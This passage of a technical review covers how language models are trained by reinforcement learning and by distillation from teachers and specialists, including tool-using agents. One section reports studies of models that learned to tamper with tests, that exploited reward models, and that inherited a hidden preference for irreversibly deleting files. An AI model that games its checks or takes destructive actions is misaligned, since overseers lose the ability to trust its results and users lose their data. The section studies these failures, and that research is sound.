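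The same training failed on the 7B and 16B models that DeepSeek tried first, and produced substantial gains only in models with at least 32 billion parameters. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. The models that failed may have succeeded too rarely at first to learn from their successes, but DeepSeek does not report their initial success rates.

### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

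R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long reasoning traces.
2. **First reinforcement learning.** The model practised on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from the stage-two model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on all 800,000.
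4. **Second reinforcement learning.** The model practised on reasoning problems and general requests together.

The cold-start traces came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable, had another of its models rewrite them in a more conversational style, and had people check the results. It did this mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
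|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after cold start | 59.0% | 57.5% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 65.9% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The cold start alone raised V3-Base from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made in more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A few thousand pieces of text passed the results of that training to the base model. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples. The first round of reinforcement learning then added 15 points on AIME and 6 in programming, but barely improved instruction following.

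In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it instead of continuing with the model it had just trained, so the new model could benefit from the first round of reinforcement learning only through the samples. AIME accuracy still rose by 4 points. That is only about one problem in 30, and the samples covered extra questions, but it is good evidence that copying can preserve what a model has learned from reward.

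DeepSeek's distilled 32B student, trained on the same samples, scored 72.6% on AIME, close to the 74.0% of the checkpoint that generated the reasoning samples. The 671B model scored 78.1%. DeepSeek gave its distilled students no reinforcement learning, in order to show what distillation could do by itself, and says that adding it could substantially improve them. Some summaries of the work wrongly report that DeepSeek concluded distilled students have nothing to gain from reward.

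The second round of reinforcement learning mainly improved answers to general requests. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because with longer training on those rewards the model learned to get higher scores from the reward model while its programming got worse.

After all four stages, R1 was only 2 points better than R1-Zero on AIME, and it was 4 points worse on GPQA Diamond and 9 points worse on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition. The copying stages made R1's output more readable and the model more widely useful, but there is little sign that they made such a large model better at mathematics than reward alone had.

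DeepSeek also tried two methods of assigning credit to individual steps and gave up on both. The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to label one as correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit errors in the scores. The second was a tree search like AlphaZero's. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position does, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search.

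### A cold start for a model that never succeeds

V3-Base could succeed without a cold start, but many models cannot on many tasks. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-9B, which takes images and text, on ten object-handling tasks in a simulator. The base model failed in all 100 test situations because every episode ended with output in an invalid format. It succeeded in 14 after fine-tuning on 1,475 examples from a teacher model, and then in 84 within 64 rounds of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

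Copying contributed 14 of the 84 successes directly, but reinforcement learning could not have produced the other 70 without it. When that training began, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 8.4% of its practice attempts, so a group of eight attempts would contain a success about half the time. The base model's groups would have contained no successes. The cold start solved this exploration problem, partly by teaching the model to write valid commands.

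### Full training for large models, copying for small ones

Many developers now use the full sequence of training stages only for their largest models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the main Qwen3 models went through four stages: a cold start on long reasoning traces, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, further fine-tuning on examples with and without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. The smaller models learned from the larger ones, first by copying their outputs and then by on-policy distillation. In Qwen's own comparison, on-policy distillation performed better than reinforcement learning and used a tenth of the GPU hours.

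Distillation can complement reinforcement learning in small models rather than replace it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for personal devices trained with both on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark and reinforcement learning. Its developers report that reinforcement learning consistently gave better results when it followed distillation than when it came directly after fine-tuning.

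Developers' disputes about copying also show that they value it. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include such outputs in the final phase of V3-Base's pretraining.

### Many specialists, one model

In 2026, developers also began using distillation to combine skills in their largest models. Mathematics, software repair, web search and conversation need different rewards. Training on all of them at once can make the skills interfere with each other, and training on them one after another can erase those learned earlier, as Wołczyk and colleagues found in robot tasks and *NetHack*.

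*GLM-5* (2026) deals with this forgetting in a final stage of on-policy distillation. The teachers are checkpoints of the model saved at the end of earlier stages, and each scores the student on problems from that teacher's training. The student makes only one attempt at each problem, because the teacher's scores replace the comparison between attempts that GRPO relies on.

Other developers train a separate specialist for each skill. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a 309-billion-parameter model trained in this way. After general fine-tuning, Xiaomi trained specialists independently, mostly by reinforcement learning. The student then wrote its own attempts, and the specialist for each problem's subject scored them. The credit for a token is

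log π_T − log π_S + αA

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the specialist and the student gave to the token, A is the credit from an outcome reward, and α is a constant. The first two terms are ordinary on-policy distillation. The last gives the student a reason to go beyond the specialist.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
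| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5% | 51.7% | 45.4% |

The student matched or nearly matched its teachers except in web search, where it closed less than a third of the gap. The web search teacher was the only one in the table trained by fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. This fits the theory that a teacher's scores provide useful credit only if the teacher has learned from outcomes, but web search differs from the other tasks in many ways. The student's creative writing score also fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although its teacher for that task was a copy of the student itself.

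DeepSeek made the same change in its next generation of models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models entirely replaced the stage that trained earlier models on all skills together. Each specialist is first trained with fine-tuning and GRPO, so learning from outcomes now happens in the teachers' training. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. To reduce noise, it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the token the student generated.

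Developers disagree about whether the student should also receive reward at this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model trained only to agree with twelve specialists, so nothing in training encouraged it to surpass them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5 kept the outcome reward to encourage the student to surpass its teachers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes repeated rounds of distillation after reinforcement learning. However, longer distillation is not always better. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation from four specialists and then declined.

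### Comparing ways to combine skills

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Xiaomi's method with the alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained one specialist each for mathematics, instruction following and software repair. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model acquired.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software repair | Average |
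|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all three together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' recorded attempts | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Combining the specialists' weights | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Copying recorded attempts worked perfectly for following instructions but did worst in software repair, where a task can take 50 turns. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because each model had one try at each repair task. The standard error is about 2 points, or 15% of the specialist's improvement, so distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning in software repair, which is 11% of that improvement, could easily be chance.

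On-policy distillation also matched its specialists at software repair after about 30,000 attempts, while mixed reinforcement learning needed its full budget of at least 150,000 to come close. But the software specialist had already trained on about 150,000 attempts, so distillation did not reduce the total.

Ma and colleagues found that a stronger teacher did not help when they replaced the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student started at 45.4% on AIME 2025 and 54.5% on AIME 2026. Training with the specialist raised these scores to 51.5% and 65.3%, while training with the larger teacher left them at 45.6% and 51.6%. When the loss covered the larger teacher's 64 most likely tokens, accuracy fell below 1%. At the start, the larger teacher's predictions differed from the student's about five times as much as those of the specialist, which had begun as a copy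 of the student.

The small Qwen3 models did learn from larger ones, but they had first copied their teachers' outputs. Xu, Sang and colleagues found a similar warm-up useful, and it may be what the failed run lacked.

Distillation may not be necessary for combining specialists' skills. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on several domains together recovered most of the specialists' gains in all eight combinations of model and tasks. For Qwen3-8B, simply merging the specialists' weights recovered 99.0% of the gains. Distillation's advantage in production may be partly organisational, because separate teams can train specialists at the same time and a failed run affects only one specialist.

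### Comparisons that developers did not publish

The R1 report includes no version of R1 that skipped the cold start but went through the same later stages. R1-Zero is the closest comparison, but it also differed in its reward and training data. The stage-by-stage scores show how performance changed as DeepSeek added each stage, but not how the final model would have performed without that stage.

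Undisclosed data make other comparisons hard to interpret. Xiaomi fine-tuned MiMo-V2-Flash on millions of responses from the company's specialised models before those models scored the student's attempts. The student's "before" scores therefore reflect an unknown amount of distillation, and the table measures only what the last round added.

Qwen3 began learning from other models' text even earlier, during pretraining. Its developers used Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics and programming, to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. A later stage of pretraining, on about 5 trillion tokens, used a larger share of reasoning and synthetic text. So even the largest Qwen3 models, which had no stronger teacher in later stages of training, had learned partly by copying earlier models before their official cold start.

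## Trials on tool-using agents that copy a teacher's whole trajectories

A language-model agent uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work on a task. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and receives the tool's output, called an observation. The record of all the turns is called a trajectory. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error message, edit a line and run the tests again. It cannot choose the edit before it has seen the error, and a bad edit changes what it observes afterwards. Unlike a reasoning trace, which the model writes entirely itself, a trajectory includes text returned by the tools.

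A student can copy a trajectory by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning and actions, with the observations as context. Ma and colleagues found this least effective in software repair. Other trials have varied how much of each trajectory the student copies, and which parts.

### How much of a trajectory to copy

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-8B on the same set of about 59,000 completed trajectories, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 worked at a command line. The copies trained on the first 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens of each trajectory (1K is 1,024 tokens). They tested the four students on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with eight attempts at each task.

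| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in six or more attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved in only one or two attempts | 15 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Going from 4K to 12K raised the number of successful attempts by 42%. Going from 12K to 16K took 43% more training time and brought no further gain. The totals at 12K and 16K were nearly equal, with 11 tasks improving and 13 getting worse, though many of these changes could be chance because each task had only eight attempts. The reported variation of two or three successes either way comes from testing the same students repeatedly, so newly trained students might differ by more.

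Some tasks required training on the longer examples. The 4K and 8K students never cracked the password hash of a compressed archive, but the 12K student did so in four of eight attempts and the 16K student in five. Their runs on this task took about 30 turns.

Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off as a trade-off between bias and estimation error. Let H be the number of the teacher's decisions that the student trains on, and N the number of trajectories. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's imitation loss over the whole task exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

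B(H) + c √[(C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N]

B(H) is the bias from cutting the trajectories short. Policies that fit the first H decisions equally well can behave differently afterwards, and B(H) is the excess loss of the worst of them. It is zero when H covers the whole task. C(H) is the logarithm of the number of policies that differ somewhere within the first H decisions, so it never decreases as H increases. The constant c depends on the largest possible loss and on how much a small error in the early decisions can grow over the rest of the task. Four times as many trajectories would roughly halve the second term, so plentiful data favour longer training examples.

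The sum can be smallest at an intermediate length, but the proof does not guarantee this. C(H) can never exceed the logarithm of the number of policies the student can represent, which is the quantity in Foster and colleagues' horizon-independent guarantee. The bound concerns how well the student predicts the teacher's actions, and Dang and colleagues caution that it does not directly predict task success. Their measurements do fit the explanation, since the 12K student predicted full 16K trajectories better than the 8K student did, and the students predicted later tokens less well even within the length they had trained on.

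### Choosing which continuations to copy

If the later parts of trajectories are hard to learn, a student might do better learning the earlier parts first. Dang and colleagues trained the 8K student further on longer versions of the trajectories that ran past 8K. In some runs they kept only some of these, chosen by the average log-probability that the 8K student gave to the new tokens.

| Training up to 16K | Successful attempts |
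|---|---|
| All at once | 110 |
| 8K first, then all continuations | 123 |
| 8K first, then a random 75% | 122 |
| 8K first, then the most predictable 75% | 126 |
| 8K first, then the least predictable 75% | 114 |

Training in two stages accounts for 13 of the 16 extra successes, and selection for the other three. The two-stage students also made four passes through the beginnings of the long trajectories instead of two, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

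Selection mattered more when the second stage went up to 12K and used only a quarter of the continuations. The most predictable quarter gave 125 successes, a random quarter 116, and the least predictable quarter 108. Using half of the continuations up to 16K took 23% less total training time than training all at once, but a random half did about as well as the most predictable half, with 121 successes against 122.

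At 16K, the student trained on the least predictable 75% of continuations solved tasks less reliably than the student trained on the most predictable 75%, but it solved more of them at least once (30 versus 26). Unusual examples may therefore widen the range of tasks a student can sometimes solve.

### Leaving out the teacher's reasoning

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) varied what the student copies from each turn. Their students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, already reasoned well on single questions but did poorly as agents. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B. One group copied the teacher's full reasoning and actions. A second copied only the actions, each placed after an empty reasoning block. A third copied the actions and a summary of the teacher's reasoning, at most two sentences long, placed between the empty block and the action. During testing, every student could reason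 in its own way before acting.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. In AppWorld, an agent writes short programs to operate everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. In SWE-bench Verified, it repairs real software.

| Training | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 32B | SWE-bench, 4B | SWE-bench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Actions only | 17.9% | 25.4% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
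| Full reasoning and actions | 29.2% | 27.8% | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Summaries and actions | 34.5% | 29.8% | 15.1% | 21.7% |
| Teacher's own score | 60.7% | 60.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

Training on actions alone at least doubled the success rate in every case. Summaries gave the highest average in all four columns, but their lead over full reasoning is statistically clear only for the 4B student on SWE-bench. All the students performed far worse than the teacher, especially in software repair, where the best 4B student solved 15% of tasks and the teacher solved 69%. The training sets were small, with 270 trajectories for AppWorld and 250 for SWE-bench.

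Actions were more useful to copy when they came from a stronger teacher. GPT-5.6 Luna solves 89% of the AppWorld tasks, but OpenAI hides its full reasoning. The 4B student reached 35% by copying only Luna's actions, and 48% when it also copied the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides.

The students never wrote summaries during testing, so the summaries must have helped by changing what the students learned. The content of the summaries mattered, since shuffling them among turns lowered the 4B student's score from 34.5% to 23.0% on AppWorld and from 15.1% to 3.7% on SWE-bench in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues. Swapping search traces caused no such drop in the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues.

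Copying the full reasoning also replaced the student's own reasoning style. On AppWorld, it cut the median length of the 4B student's reasoning blocks from 541 tokens to 70, close to the teacher's 66, and the share of early blocks containing "Wait" fell from 98% to 5%. The student that copied only actions had a median of 219 tokens and still wrote "Wait" in 90% of its early blocks.

Copying actions alone worked only under particular conditions. To preserve the students' other abilities, the researchers mixed in text that each student had written before training and penalised the KL divergence from its original predictions on that text. This worked when the text came from mathematics and general conversation, but when it came from AppWorld, the 4B student that copied only actions did not improve. The penalty kept that student close to its own poor play, whereas a similar penalty in AlphaStar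 kept the agent close to skilled human play. The researchers also had to remove the teacher's short comments around each action, because with them the same student scored 4.6%, less than before training.

### Execution or reasoning

Kopiczko and colleagues expected copying the teacher's actions to be enough, partly because Sinha and colleagues had argued that language models fail at long, simple tasks in execution (carrying out a plan) rather than in reasoning (deciding what the plan should be). If a student reasons well but executes badly, the teacher's actions may be all it needs to copy.

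The student may be only modestly worse than the teacher at executing each turn. The teacher averages 44 turns per task on SWE-bench. If no error could be corrected, a 69% success rate on tasks of that length would require getting 99.2% of turns right, and a 15% success rate would require 95.8%. Real agents can correct some errors, so these figures are only illustrative.

Written reasoning helps models execute tasks. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up and add a series of numbers within a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without reasoning, while R1 could complete more than 100. Reasoning also stopped models from making more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which greater size did not do.

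The copied behaviour also depended on reasoning, and was not a fixed routine that the student could follow without it. When Kopiczko and colleagues turned off reasoning in the 32B student that had learned from summaries, its SWE-bench score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%.

Copying actions alone worked, which fits the view that execution was the weak point but does not prove it. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying it out. But a teacher's action on AppWorld also reveals the plan, because it shows which step to take next. The gain from summaries suggests that the 4B student also did not fully understand why the teacher chose each step.

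### Persistence, recovery and stopping

Students readily pick up a teacher's persistence but may improve much less at solving the tasks. On SWE-bench, the 4B student of Kopiczko and colleagues averaged 10 turns per task and solved 3% of tasks before copying. Afterwards, students of that size took 55 to 63 turns, more than the teacher's 44, but solved at most 15%.

The 4B students ran out of tokens before finishing more often than the teacher did. On SWE-bench, the teacher exhausted its token budget in 15% of attempts, while the students did so in 16% after copying actions alone, 44% after copying full reasoning and 53% after copying summaries. The researchers cut trajectories that were too long for training, so the students may have seen too few endings of long tasks.

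Dang and colleagues' student models showed the opposite fault when trained only on the beginnings of trajectories. When fixing a web-scraping program, the 4K student sometimes treated output it had read as acceptable even though it was faulty. About two thirds of the trajectories were longer than 8K tokens, so the 4K and 8K students never trained on the endings of these. The only endings in their training data came early, which may have taught them to stop early.

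The 16K student sometimes carried on too long. In the same task, it often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and then broke the program while trying to fix it. Its successful runs averaged 12.7 turns over all tasks, compared with 10.8 for the 12K student. The evidence that it persisted needlessly is fairly thin, however, because its higher average may partly reflect success at tasks that need more turns. In another of Dang and colleagues' examples, a text-editing task, the 4K student had the longest runs, at 28 turns.

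Students trained on longer examples also recovered from errors in more attempts. One task requires the agent to update the build of an old Fortran program, and the build always fails at first. The 4K student succeeded in two of eight attempts, the 8K and 12K students in three, and the 16K student in seven. Across all tasks, the number of successful attempts that included a failed command rose from 61 at 4K to 83 at 16K. But such attempts made up 78% of all successes at 4K and 75% at 16K, so recovery improved no faster than overall performance.

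Recovering from its own mistakes is a harder test for a student, since a teacher's trajectories mostly show the teacher's mistakes. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, trained Qwen3-14B with a teacher that was the same model given written advice about the tasks. One student learned from the teacher's complete trajectories. Another learned the actions the teacher would take at points the student itself had reached, much as in DAgger. The two did almost equally well when they started tasks from the beginning. The first succeeded on 84.9% of questions that require tools and 75.6% of simulated shopping tasks, and the second on 85.2% and 79.4%.

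The researchers then had the students take over unfinished attempts in which the untrained model had made mistakes. The student trained from points in its own attempts recovered best. The one that had copied complete trajectories succeeded about as often as the weakest student in the study, though it had clearly done better than that student when both began tasks from the start. The training examples may explain these results, since an uncorrected error was present in 83% to 85% of those that began from the student's own attempts but in only 14% to 19% of those that began from the teacher's. This is compounding error in a new setting, and DAgger's remedy of training on states the learner reaches itself still helps.

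Student models can learn to recover from failures by copying a teacher if the examples include recoveries. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model on a teacher's recovery decisions substantially improved a command-line agent and cut requests to the teacher by about 55% compared with using the teacher throughout.

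A student may also vary its actions less than its teacher does. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on Claude's trajectories. The student used every kind of action the teacher used, but its choices were more predictable.

### Dispositions that pass over with the behaviour

Students can also pick up tendencies that nobody intended to teach. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a programming exercise in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 15,599 solutions that passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. Models fine-tuned on these solutions hardly cheated at first. But after reinforcement learning with the test as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 85% to 96% of problems, depending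 on how the researchers sampled its answers. It almost always cheated by rewriting the test.

The same model did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Copying a few examples apparently let it find cheats it had not found by exploring, as a cold start does for honest solutions, and reward then made the cheating common. Filtering for solutions that passed the test could not remove the cheats, because they had passed too. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, hardly cheated even after copying the same examples.

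A student can pick up a teacher's tendency even when no training example shows it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. In a simulation of up to eight turns, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of episodes, compared with 6% for the untrained model. A control student, whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions, did so in 11%. When the instructions forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied.

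The size of the effect varied widely between training runs. In a simpler one-turn test, students from three runs chose a destructive action first in 60%, 9% and 38% of trials. The training plans were also only about a sentence long, so this result does not show that a disposition can pass through long trajectories. Dang, Xie and Younis also trained one student on longer transcripts from a teacher that preferred to give every user full access to files. In 2 of 26 tasks, the student's first change to file permissions gave every user full access, which they say could be chance.

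Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that such hidden transfer depends heavily on the training set-up. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a student on the numbers. When the animal was a wolf, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about preferences such as its favourite animal, compared with 9% before training. The rate fell to about 13% when they tested the student without the standard opening instructions used in training. The effect was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, although a model from that family was the main student in the deletion experiments. Those experiments also used LoRA, so they don't show whether a deletion preference would survive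 full fine-tuning.

What a model learns with its reasoning turned off also affects how it behaves with reasoning turned on. Kopiczko and colleagues took the idea of copying actions alone from a 2025 safety study by Chua and colleagues, who trained reasoning models on narrowly harmful behaviour with the reasoning turned off. The models became harmful more broadly, and remained so when their reasoning was turned back on. Some such changes are easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples suppressed the broadly harmful behaviour a model had developed after training on insecure code.

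## Trials of what outcome reward and teacher scoring add to agents that have already copied

An agent that has copied a teacher's trajectories usually still performs well below the teacher. Developers can train it further with a reward for completed tasks, or have a teacher score each token of the agent's own attempts.

### Reward after copying

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for software repair on about 12,600 successful trajectories from two stronger models, keeping only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from less than 10% to 57.8% after copying, then to 61.4% after further training with a reward for passing a program's tests. Copying therefore added well over 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and reward added 18 more. Each score has a standard error of about 2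 points, so the size of the gain from reward is uncertain.

The object-handling agent in *EmbodyAgent* gained much more from reward, but it also had more left to learn after copying. Reward can also add nothing. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports four attempts to apply reinforcement learning to versions of Qwen3-32B that had copied trajectories from Claude models. None of these models improved in 100 rounds.

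### Software agents trained by reward alone

Together AI trained its main agent, DeepSWE, without copying. It started from Qwen3-32B and earned a reward of 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. After 200 steps on 4,500 problems, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%, slightly above the 40.2% scored by SWE-agent-LM-32B, which had copied Claude's trajectories. Agents that copied larger or better sets of trajectories have since scored higher than DeepSWE.

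| Agent | Starting model | Training on software tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Reward only | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-8B | Copying only | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-32B | Copying only | 52.6% |
| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Copying only | 57.8% |
| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Copying, then reward | 61.4% |

The closest comparison to DeepSWE is *SWE-Lego* (2026), which fine-tuned the same Qwen3-32B on 18,000 checked trajectories and scored 10 points higher. But the two agents trained on different problems, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists them with different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools. DeepSWE also benefited from copying, since Qwen3-32B had already learned from long reasoning traces. Its starting success rate was 23%, high enough that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 88% of the time.

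DeepSWE was trained with outcome reward, which assigns credit crudely. If an agent fixed the bug in its first ten steps and then edited unrelated files until it ran out of time, a passing test would reinforce all of these actions. Together AI therefore excluded attempts that reached a limit on time, length or steps, so that reward reinforced only attempts the agent had chosen to submit. In a test on a 14B model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

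### A research agent with up to 75 turns

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined copying, teacher scoring and reward in an agent that searches the web and examines pages and images. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 27,000 demonstrations averaging about 25 useful rounds of tool use each. They then applied reinforcement learning, basing the reward mainly on a larger model's grade for the final answer.

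Reward rose very slowly at first. The copied agent was still unreliable over long attempts, and a single grade after dozens of tool calls gave little information about which search had gone wrong. Slow progress was also expensive, because generating the 512 attempts for one step took about 15 minutes early on and up to 36 minutes later. Tai and colleagues therefore added teacher scoring for the first five steps. Each token received extra credit proportional to

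(1 − r)(log π_T − log π_S)

where r is the reward for the whole attempt and the second factor is the ordinary teacher score. The teacher thus corrected poor attempts most, and it did not score fully correct ones at all.

In a ten-step comparison, the agent with teacher scoring scored higher at both checkpoints than the agent without it. But its score fell between the checkpoints even as it agreed more with the teacher, so the main run used teacher scoring for only the first five steps. Ten steps are too few to show that outcome reward would have failed without the teacher, but the results suggest that teacher scoring gives a faster start.

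Tai and colleagues also raised the limit on tool use from 25 turns to 50 and then 75. A run with teacher scoring that allowed 75 turns from the start did no better early on and later got worse. When the agent's choices became too uniform and progress stopped, the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and added a bonus for variety, after which the score rose again. These comparisons rest on single runs, which the researchers monitored on BrowseComp-V³, one of the benchmarks they used for the final results.

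### Teacher scoring, reward or both

*ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compared outcome reward with teacher scoring on household chores in the text simulator ALFWorld, purchases in the simulated shop WebShop, and questions that require a search engine. The students had not copied trajectories first. The teachers had learned the tasks from outcome reward, and the 4B model trained by reward was the teacher of the two smaller students. The table shows average success rates over the three tasks.

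| Student | Before | Outcome reward | Teacher scoring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.7% | 33.2% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 1.7B | 15.6% | 40.3% | 64.9% | 71.6% |
| 4B | 19.2% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 71.1% |

Teacher scoring helped the smaller students far more than reward did, while the 4B student did equally well with either. This is probably partly because the smaller students found fewer successes to learn from when exploring. The 0.6B model initially solved 0.8% of ALFWorld tasks, so a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success only 6% of the time, compared with 89% for the 4B model. But the 4B model also started at 0.8% in WebShop, and reward alone brought it to 82%. Its early failures there may have been easy to correct.

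The combined method gradually shifts weight from the teacher's scores to the reward. Keeping the weights fixed cut the 0.6B student's success in WebShop from 86.7% to 49.2%. With the gradual shift, students of all three sizes outperformed their teachers by small margins in ALFWorld and WebShop, but not in search. The ALFWorld and WebShop scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each benchmark had 128 test tasks, so a lead of 6 points amounts to 8 tasks.

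Teacher scoring did much worse when the teacher had not learned from outcomes. In *Beyond Timestamps* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a copy of the student with task advice in its prompt. Training a 3B student on this teacher's scores alone raised its success in ALFWorld from 21.9% to 28.1%, while outcome reward raised it to 75.0%. On search questions, the teacher's scores reduced accuracy from 31.7% to zero. But combining the scores with outcome reward worked better than outcome reward alone on most tasks.

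Giving the teacher more information does not always help. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a complete successful demonstration at every turn, and the agent became worse than it was before training. The teacher gave higher scores to the demonstration's actions even where they did not suit the agent's situation.

### Why equal weights neglect later turns

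Ordinary on-policy distillation weights every token equally. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, measured how this divides the loss among the turns of an attempt in ALFWorld. The first turn accounted for about a quarter of the loss, and the last third of turns for 3.6% to 4.5%. Few attempts lasted that long, and the measured disagreement with the teacher was also smaller in late turns.

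As in the mathematics attempts that Xin and colleagues studied, close agreement does not show that the student has learned what to do. Suppose that the text so far forces a share λ of the next token's probability in both models. Zhou and colleagues prove that

measured KL ≤ (1 − λ) × KL over the remaining choices

If λ is 0.9, the measured disagreement is at most a tenth of the real disagreement. In late turns of ALFWorld, failed attempts often had lower KL than successful ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to failing agents repeating themselves.

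*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the student's text becomes steadily less predictable to the teacher as an attempt goes on. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because the average of −log π_T over the student's tokens equals the student's own uncertainty plus the reverse KL. Tan and colleagues found that students remain uncertain in late turns even where the gap to the teacher is small.

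TurnOPD gives turn t the weight

(1 − α) nₜ/N + α/T

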